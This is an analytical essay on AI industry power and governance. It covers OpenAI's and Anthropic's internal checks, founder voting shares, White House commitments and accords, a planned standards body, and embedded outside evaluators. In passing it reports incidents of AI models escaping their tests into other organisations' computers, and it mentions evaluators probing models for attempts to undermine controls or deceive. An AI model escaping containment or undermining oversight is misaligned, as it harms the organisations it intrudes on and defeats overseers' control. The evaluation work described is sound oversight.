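The gap in chips will probably last longer than the gap in models. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) find that Huawei produces about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia, measured as chips produced times performance per chip. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, mainly because of US export controls. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of advanced memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

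Buyers elsewhere can't turn to Huawei for now either. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that the company had put off selling its AI chips abroad. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* is more hopeful, noting that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) correctly forecast that the United States would keep its advantage in total computing power, but it overestimated Chinese models, which it expected to match American ones within the year.

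### What newcomers have managed anyway

Defenders of competition can answer that having the most money, data and computers has not guaranteed a company first place. Microsoft, Google and Meta had far more of all three than OpenAI or Anthropic in 2023, yet the two younger companies shared the top of Epoch's index throughout 2026. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceX, which took over xAI, a company founded in 2023.

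Followers also need much less computing power than pioneers. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released six and a half months later in January 2026, scored slightly higher. Epoch estimates that it took about 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train, roughly an eighty-sixth as many. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, Kimi K2.5 would have taken less than an eighth as many calculations as Grok 4.

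AI Now's financial predictions have also held up poorly. In 2025 it wrote that AI had no profit-making uses and was a bubble, citing Anthropic's valuation of $61.5 billion. Anthropic now takes in more than that in a year, although revenue isn't profit and investors may yet be disappointed. AI Now did hedge on whether the industry's power would last, also calling it "contingent, and poised for disruption".

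But most of the successful newcomers relied on the incumbents' help. OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers, and Anthropic needed Amazon's and Google's. Inflection lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. SpaceX built its own data centre, but one of the richest men in the world backed it, and it filled the centre with Nvidia chips. AI Now seems right that few can enter chips and large-scale computing, but it seems to have underestimated how many can build a good model.

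### Measurements that would favour one side

Several figures could move this dispute over the next few years. The thresholds here are rough.

| Measurement | Would favour dispersal | Would favour lasting control |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that reach first place | Several new ones by 2030 | The same two or three |
| Lag of the best open-weight model | Under six months, in cybersecurity too | Over a year, or the main developers stop publishing |
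| Three largest owners' share of AI computing power | Well below two-thirds | Higher than now |
| Time organisations take to adopt new models | Years, even for armies and ministries | Months |
| Safety laws that all the leading companies oppose | Some pass and take effect | None do |
| Time between a model's first internal use and its sale | Weeks | A year or more |

Outsiders can already follow most of these, but they depend on the companies for the last one, which affects how to read the others. Raschka notes that developers may have reached their published scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model privately for six months before selling it, and an open-weight rival appears three months after sales begin, the published lag is three months and the actual lag is nine. If the private period grew to a year, the actual lag would rise to 15 months while the published lag stayed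 at three.

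## Have the checks inside AI companies held?

People inside a frontier developer can see things that outsiders can't, including models the company uses for months before selling them. An internal board or committee therefore has a better chance than any customer or journalist of stopping a bad decision in time. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to set up such bodies, and both have since changed the arrangements. Such a body has openly dismissed a chief executive only once, and he was reinstated within a week.

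### How OpenAI's board lost

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It soon needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled this subsidiary and could dismiss its managers. OpenAI also capped investors' profits. The earliest investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

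On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was set to return and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). An independent review later concluded that the board dismissed him over a breakdown in trust, not over worries about AI safety, so the episode can't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model.

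The episode does show that formal power may give a board little actual control. Nobody disputed that the board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. But more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many of them were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no employees. Michels observed that party leaders could get their way by offering to resign, and Altman's dismissal had a similar effect.

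Staff who can refuse orders normally count as a restraint on a chief executive. OpenAI's staff defied the board instead, so their power to walk out protected the chief executive the board was trying to control. The directors made this more likely by explaining almost nothing to employees or investors. A board with published evidence and a successor ready might have won, and one failure doesn't prove that every board would lose.

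### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

OpenAI replaced the arrangement in October 2025. It turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The restructuring removed the profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake and kept the right to appoint and remove every director of the business.

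The attorneys general of California and Delaware had some leverage because OpenAI wanted them not to oppose the change. In a memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI confirmed the foundation's right to choose the directors. It also gave the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks this protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

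The power to halt one release may be more useful than the power to dismiss the chief executive, which the board had in 2023. Dismissal is so drastic that directors will rarely try it, and employees who admire the chief executive may revolt. They have much less reason to revolt over a two-month product delay. The committee's authority also appears in an agreement with a public official, who has his own reasons to make sure OpenAI honors the agreement.

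The check's weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who are supposed to overrule the company are largely the people who run it. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School told Fortune (2026) that Altman had selected the current board himself, and that its members are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". Fried doesn't expect them to do anything extreme soon, but he worries about their successors and gives the example of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked for about twenty years, and then the two sides went to court over sales in Israeli-occupied territory.

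OpenAI has taken steps to reduce the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. Because Kolter has no duty to the company's shareholders, he has one less reason to let a release through, though he still needs other committee members to agree before he can block one.

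Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can step in, but if it does nothing, the decision stands. Committees are often slow, divided or short of information, and under this rule each of those failings makes release more likely. If the committee had to approve every frontier model before release, the same failings would delay release instead.

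Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024 to enforce its original promise, arguing that Altman and others had betrayed a charity. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a binding promise, so founders of other AI companies learned very little about whether a court would hold them to a mission statement. OpenAI had meanwhile dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Fried thinks this matters less than it seems, which is plausible, because a word in a mission statement restrains managers only if somebody is willing and able to enforce it.

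### Anthropic's trust and its empty seat

Anthropic's founders wanted a body that could resist investors but not run the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company and expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. They hold Class T shares, whose only purpose is to choose directors. Lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trustees would elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

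The trust was slow to get its board majority. The company's charter, as quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, required the last step by 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The post's writer thought that Anthropic had already raised that much and that the trust probably had its majority, but Anthropic did not announce until 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust made up most of the board. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the trust really elects a majority as promised.

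The trust's appointees then held their majority for about a month. Jay Kreps, one of the four, resigned in May, and loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by shareholders. For at least four months, if the board had split evenly over a dangerous model, the charter then in force would have given the deciding vote to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees kept all their powers and could have restored the majority by filling the seat.

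The directors don't have to vote in blocs. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, might side with the Amodeis, and a director elected by shareholders might side with the trust. But a majority that exists only when every seat is full is a weak safeguard, and the trustees apparently haven't treated a vacancy as urgent.

The trustees choose one another by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). They must first notify a committee of Anthropic's board, on which Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits. The founders helped to pick the original five trustees. Only one of those five, the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was among the four trustees in office in November, so the founders' influence over the membership has probably faded. This arrangement meets Madison's demand that officeholders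 should not owe their places to the people they restrain. But it also produces the kind of self-appointed guardian he distrusted, because nobody outside the company can remove a trustee who stops paying attention.

Shah runs a global health charity. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) portrays the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's best-known safety researcher was Christiano, who left in 2024 for a government job and now sits on OpenAI's foundation. Trustees with other backgrounds can still ask good questions, but they may depend on the company's staff to explain the answers.

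### What outsiders can't read

For years Anthropic did not publish the agreement that governs the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued in 2024 that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms nobody outside the company could examine. Anthropic had said this would take a large supermajority, but not how large. In early October 2026 it had still not published the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement, and loops noted that the voting agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

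Public descriptions of the trust's powers seem to conflict. A *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust can block important decisions under provisions Anthropic has not disclosed. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's stock market filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Both could be true if the trust can block rare events, such as a sale of the company, but not ordinary decisions. The earlier charter covered one such rare event, requiring Anthropic to warn the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else.

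Anthropic gives the trustees reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it, so they should learn of the decision in time. But they can act only by advising the company or working through the directors they elect. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board make such decisions. OpenAI's rules are clearer than Anthropic's on this point because they name a committee and specify what it can halt.

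### A new share for the founders

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it added a second special share to the one held by the trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds this single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. The shares sold to the public together carry the other 49.9%, however many Anthropic issues.

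The founders' share lets them choose who fills the three board seats that the trust doesn't control. Until the flotation, holders of preferred stock, mostly venture investors, elected one of those directors, but that right then passed to the founders. Amazon and Google, the largest outside shareholders, have no general vote. Zinner puts their stakes at 14.6% and 13.4%, both in non-voting shares.

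Anthropic has therefore kept its promise to protect the company from investors who might put profit first. Its bills can still put it under commercial pressure. It has about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the year after September 2026, nearly all for computing. That is about $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than the roughly $5.6 billion a month it took in during the third quarter. With the roughly $117 billion it raised in November, it can cover these bills for now. But a company with fixed bills of this size can't easily hold a product back for long, even if no shareholder can tell it what to do.

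The employees' votes are harder to assess. Employees receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on certain matters. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard in September, described these votes as tie-breakers on some issues. Mowshowitz read the filing and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

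If he is right, Anthropic's chief executive and staff could defeat the trustees by voting. OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated an independent board in 2023 by threatening to leave. The voting power could be seen as a weakness in the trust or as a safeguard, since there should be some way to overrule trustees who choose their own successors if they go badly wrong. Because employees have a say, the founders can't overrule the trustees alone. But the employees work for the founders and most of them own shares, so they are unlikely to side with the trustees when a lot of money is at stake.

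### Why founders' votes may age badly

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, two scholars of corporate law, made the best-known case against permanent special voting shares in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accept that a brilliant founder may be worth protecting from impatient investors when a company first sells shares. But they argue that the benefit tends to shrink as technology changes and founders get older or lose interest, so the best person to run a company in its tenth year may be a poor choice in its thirtieth. One of their examples is Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties, when people were disputing his mental capacity in court.

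The costs also grow, because founders usually sell or give away shares while keeping their votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that such founders will keep control even when this harms the company, since they bear only a small part of the loss and get all the benefits of being in charge. They propose that special voting rights expire after a fixed period, perhaps ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

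Anthropic's founders fit this pattern unusually well. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of the seven owns about 240 million shares, which together make up roughly 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and could give away 98% without losing a say over the Class F share.

The more of their shares Anthropic's founders give away, the less financial reason they have to give up control. Suppose their control one day makes the company worth $50 billion less than it would be under other leaders. With 10% of the shares, the founders would together gain $5 billion by stepping aside. After giving away 80% of those shares, they would gain $1 billion, and after giving away 98%, only $100 million.

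At an AI company, a founder's smaller financial stake can also be an advantage, because someone who has given away most of a fortune is less tempted to release a dangerous model for money. Bebchuk and Kastiel were concerned with shareholders, who want the person in charge to care about the share price, but the public may prefer someone who doesn't care about it too much. Bebchuk and Kastiel's point that judgement can decline while control stays the same applies to both groups.

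The Class F share has no fixed end date, but it lapses once the number of founders in their joint company, out of the original seven, has been below three for 90 days. If each founder had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the share would have about an even chance of lasting 20 years. The 5% figure is invented, and founders who enjoy their work may leave much less often. Once enough of them have left, the board will split into three groups elected in different years, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains, so a new majority shareholder could not replace every director at once.

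### The case for founder control

Anthropic argues in its filing that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They wrote the mission and gave up other jobs for it, unlike someone who simply buys shares. Their special share also makes a hostile takeover almost impossible, which matters if the company's models are dangerous in the wrong hands. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter. Musk offered so much that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, whatever they thought of him as the owner of a public forum.

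Some financial evidence also favours founder control. The finance professor Jay Ritter, whose figures Lichtenberg reports, found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Part of the difference may arise because founders of very promising companies can insist on special votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel would also expect founder control to work best in those first three years. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, found that two years after flotation, companies with permanent special votes were worth about as much as those whose special votes expire. After seven years or more, they were worth significantly less.

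Founder control therefore seems easier to defend in a company's first decade than in its third. But in AI the first decade may matter most, because many people at these companies expect the most important decisions to come in the next five years. If they are right, the objection about ageing founders will apply too late to help, and what matters is whether anyone can overrule the founders now. At Anthropic, the trust's four directors can do so if all four are in place and agree.

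### The promise to pause

Anthropic's most specific check on itself was a rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The rule required the company to stop training or releasing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what those models could do, regardless of what competitors were doing. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic argued publicly that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* magazine that halting alone would not have helped anyone while rivals raced ahead. Anthropic added that the science of testing was less settled than it had expected, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a line. It also said that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that one company could not achieve some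 of the strongest security measures by itself.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the policy, Anthropic promises regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. It would still delay development if it believed the danger of catastrophe was serious and that it had a significant lead. The second condition will be hard to meet while rivals catch up as quickly as they did in November 2026.

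The reasoning may be correct, but Anthropic could have reasoned the same way in 2023, when it made the promise and already had rivals. People outside the company relied on the rule to hold when it became hard to keep, and the company withdrew it as that time came closer. Even if the change was wise, it affects how far the remaining promises can be trusted.

The board and the trust did not prevent the change. Changes to the policy need the board's approval, after consultation with the trust, and in February the trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board. The trustees may have fully agreed with the change, but they published no opinion of their own, so outsiders cannot tell whether they examined it carefully or let it pass.

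Anthropic still held back Mythos in April, after it had dropped the rule. But its leaders chose to do so, and their choice doesn't show that anyone inside the company could have forced them to.

### Where one person has the votes

Meta never promised anything like a trust. According to *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), Mark Zuckerberg has more than 60% of Meta's shareholder votes, although he owns only about an eighth of its shares. He can therefore replace any director who opposes him. The board could have advised him against the decision not to give Muse Spark away, but it could not have stopped him for long.

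Musk's position at SpaceX is similar. The company, which now owns xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026, and he holds a majority of the votes. Shareholders who think he has harmed the company may also find it hard to sue. Renta describes a change in the law of Texas, where SpaceX is now based, that lets companies require a holding of up to 3% of the stock before anyone can bring such a case. *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* (Cousins, 2026) gives SpaceX's valuation after its flotation as more than $2 trillion, so a 3% holding would be worth about $60 billion.

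xAI did once have a modest commitment of its own. Musk set it up in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, and the company dropped that status the following year without announcing it, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who inside could stop a release that the chief executive wants |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation | The foundation's safety committee |
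| Anthropic | The trust chooses four, the founders three | A majority of the board, if it takes up the question |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody whom he could not replace |
| SpaceX | Musk | Nobody whom he could not replace |

OpenAI and Anthropic clearly have stronger checks than Meta and SpaceX. Their safeguards have gaps, but an employee at either company who believed a model was too dangerous to release could take the evidence to people whom the chief executive can't simply dismiss. At Meta or SpaceX, that employee would have to persuade the one person who controls the shareholder vote, or go outside the company.

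Public benefit status does little to change this. It allows directors to put the public's interests ahead of profit, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can compel them to do so. Outsiders harmed by a company's decision have no claim under that law. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

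### Drift, open revision and stronger checks

Critics tend to describe all these changes as one long retreat. The record is more mixed than that.

| Change | How it happened | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: most of the directors who dismissed Altman leave | The rule stayed and the people applying it changed | Weaker |
| OpenAI, 2025: profit caps removed | Open revision | Weaker |
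| OpenAI, 2025: committee may halt a release | Open revision | Stronger |
| xAI, 2024: public benefit status dropped | Unannounced revision | Weaker |
| Anthropic, February 2026: promise to pause removed | Open revision | Weaker |
| Anthropic, April 2026: trust reaches its majority | An old promise took effect | Stronger while every seat is full |
| Anthropic, November 2026: founders' share created | A new layer beside an old rule | Stronger against investors, weaker against founders |
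| Anthropic, 2023 to 2026: still five trustees | Drift | Weaker |

Only the last row is a clear case of drift, much like that of the inspectors whose numbers stayed the same while the factories multiplied. When Anthropic created the trust's shares in 2023, investors valued the company at about $4 billion. In May 2026 they valued it at $965 billion, more than 200 times as much, and it now sells to armies, hospitals and much of the software industry. The trust that oversees it still had five places, one of them empty, and its members had other careers.

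The companies made most of the other changes openly. They announced them, gave reasons and sometimes negotiated with officials, and critics could argue against them at the time. That is better than letting the rules weaken unnoticed, because people can see what they have lost. But the changes also show that the written rules have not constrained the companies that wrote them very much. Anthropic's leaders could change the pause commitment once they disagreed with it, and OpenAI's could replace the profit caps once the caps made it harder to raise money.

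The clearest gain came from outside the companies, when OpenAI's committee got written authority to halt a release in a settlement with an attorney general who could have held up the recapitalisation by objecting. Anthropic's trust got its majority through a schedule that the founders wrote for themselves in 2023, when control of the company was worth much less. Both examples suggest the best time to strengthen an internal check is while a company still needs something from someone else.

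### What a real test would look like

No publicly known case convincingly shows that the checks inside AI companies have held. In a convincing case, a board or committee would stop a profitable release that the chief executive wanted. The model would have to be ready to sell, and the decision would have to overrule managers who had argued for the release. The decision would also have to last, and the people who made it would have to keep their positions. OpenAI's directors overruled their chief executive in 2023, but their decision lasted less than a week and most of them lost their seats.

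Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, delaying its release by three months would cost about $1.7 billion. Directors would have to accept this loss based on test results that reasonable people might interpret differently, while a competitor prepared to release a similar model.

The lack of any known veto could mean that the checks don't work, or that they work so well that managers never propose anything the committee would reject. A rough calculation shows that several years without a veto are only weak evidence that the checks don't work. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a committee would veto a release when it should, and a 10% chance each year of a release that deserves a veto. After five years without a veto, the observer should lower the first estimate only to about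 37%. A single well-documented veto would raise it close to 100%.

Companies could give outsiders more evidence of whether their checks work without waiting for a crisis. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust could each publish, after a delay, how often they asked for changes to a release, how often they got them and whether any member dissented. Smaller refusals would also be useful evidence, such as a launch delayed by three weeks or a safeguard added over a manager's objection. The outside evaluators now working inside both companies may see some of these disputes. Publishing such records would at least partly answer Aprill's complaint about OpenAI that it's "really hard to know how well a company is governed".

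## Have the checks from outside held?

OpenAI and Anthropic could change their internal safeguards fairly easily because they had written them. A rule that somebody else enforces should be harder for them to change. Outsiders have tried many ways to constrain AI companies, from voluntary promises made at the White House to a European law with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. The weakest depend entirely on the company's goodwill, while the strongest could force it to take a model off the market.

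### What became of the 2023 promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting the models' weights from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House set no penalty for breaking a promise and assigned nobody to check that the companies kept their promises.

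For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the 16 companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if it had published evidence that it was keeping that part of its promise. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

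OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The scores listed for the companies average 52.5%, though different versions of the paper give the average as 52%, 53% or 54%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so this was one of the more important promises.

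The scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company might guard its weights well and keep quiet about it, since describing its defences would help attackers. Some of the zeros also went to companies that hardly develop models at all. Conversely, 14 companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, often because they made no models that produce either. Outsiders could confirm only about half of the promises more than 15 months after nearly all the companies had signed, but that doesn't show that the companies broke the rest.

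The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. The first seven companies to sign also scored higher than the later ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, their high scores partly reflect what they would have done anyway.

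### A "morally binding" accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia made a new set of promises to President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new name for AI in general, calls for four layers of controls and audits. It followed a run of incidents in which AI models had got out of their tests and into other organisations' computers.

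| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | Monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keeps them from hacking |
| 2 | An internal team | Makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assesses whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes any problems |

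Mark Zuckerberg said the accord's auditors would report to company boards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, and Görgen points out that no public authority receives the reports. A company that breaks the accord faces no set penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" without saying what they would be. Trump also floated a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, but gave it no members, timetable or powers.

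The fourth layer is only as independent as the board it belongs to. At Meta and at SpaceX, which owns xAI, the man an audit might embarrass controls who sits on the board that will read it. The layer is a stronger check at OpenAI, whose safety committee can halt a release.

Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the companies making them and let the public verify the results. The accord is better targeted than the 2023 promises, since most of its signatories build frontier models. But it is hardly more precise or easier for the public to verify, because a company can largely decide for itself what counts as adequate control and doesn't have to publish anything.

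Some signatories took a modest view of the accord. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. The accord may already have had some effect, since Anthropic and OpenAI both cited it when they let in outside evaluators that autumn.

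### The plan for an industry standards body

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that the three companies hoped to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July had called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release.

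The AI safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would set rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors and specify how companies should carry out their existing promises, according to 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The planners disagree about whether it should also test models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, and Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give it early versions of their models (giga.law, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). But some planners doubt that the centre has the resources to keep up.

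The new body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is also private, but federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The AI companies' plan has no such agency behind it, and a member expelled from the new body could keep building models. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the body's enforcement powers remain unspecified.

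The three companies had first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected publicly. The administration then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

Defenders of self-regulation have several good arguments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Hassabis thinks most of the money would have to come from industry, because large-scale testing needs first-rate engineers and a lot of computing power. Wang and colleagues are not enthusiastic about self-regulation, but they grant that voluntary rules let companies try different approaches and apply the same standards in many countries.

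Others distrust government oversight. The voluntary review that Trump ordered in June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days to vet a model before release. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the order overall but told the Associated Press that it gave the director of the National Security Agency too much discretion. He feared that the government could "weaponize" the process against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic (Newsday, 2026). His fear is reasonable, since the Department of War had tried to punish Anthropic over a contract.

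American nuclear power is probably the defenders' best precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends engineers to inspect and grade every plant. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits the institute with making the industry much safer, because every utility knew that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. AI companies are in a similar position, since a disaster at one would probably bring harsh laws for the rest.

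But the institute had trouble with an unwilling member. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The top executives left only after the institute followed the shutdown with a letter to the owner's board. Peer inspection worked there because a public agency could close the plant.

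Competitors object that the three companies would write rules for everyone else. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, but the body's own standards would determine when their models become capable enough to need assessing. A threshold that looks sensible on safety grounds could also be expensive for a small rival to meet.

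### What outside evaluators may publish

An evaluator who works inside a company can check the company's claims against its records. Anthropic began allowing this in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had given employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators could see that information and share their conclusions. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be independent, which rules out owning its shares.

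METR has six employees at Anthropic, with company equipment and desks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The first report under this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Outsiders most need this kind of internal information, since an intelligence explosion would start in a company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that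 it "could accelerate other AI developers".

The explanation is plausible. A detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help its rivals do the same, which could be bad for safety and would certainly be bad for Anthropic. Readers can't tell which concern weighed more. They do know how much is missing, because METR had the right to disclose the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusions, but METR doesn't sell AI models.

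OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The projects are short and specific. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

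Sam Altman had promised more than this on 12 September, when he pledged to match Anthropic by giving evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet that pledge. Many AI safety researchers told NPR much the same (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

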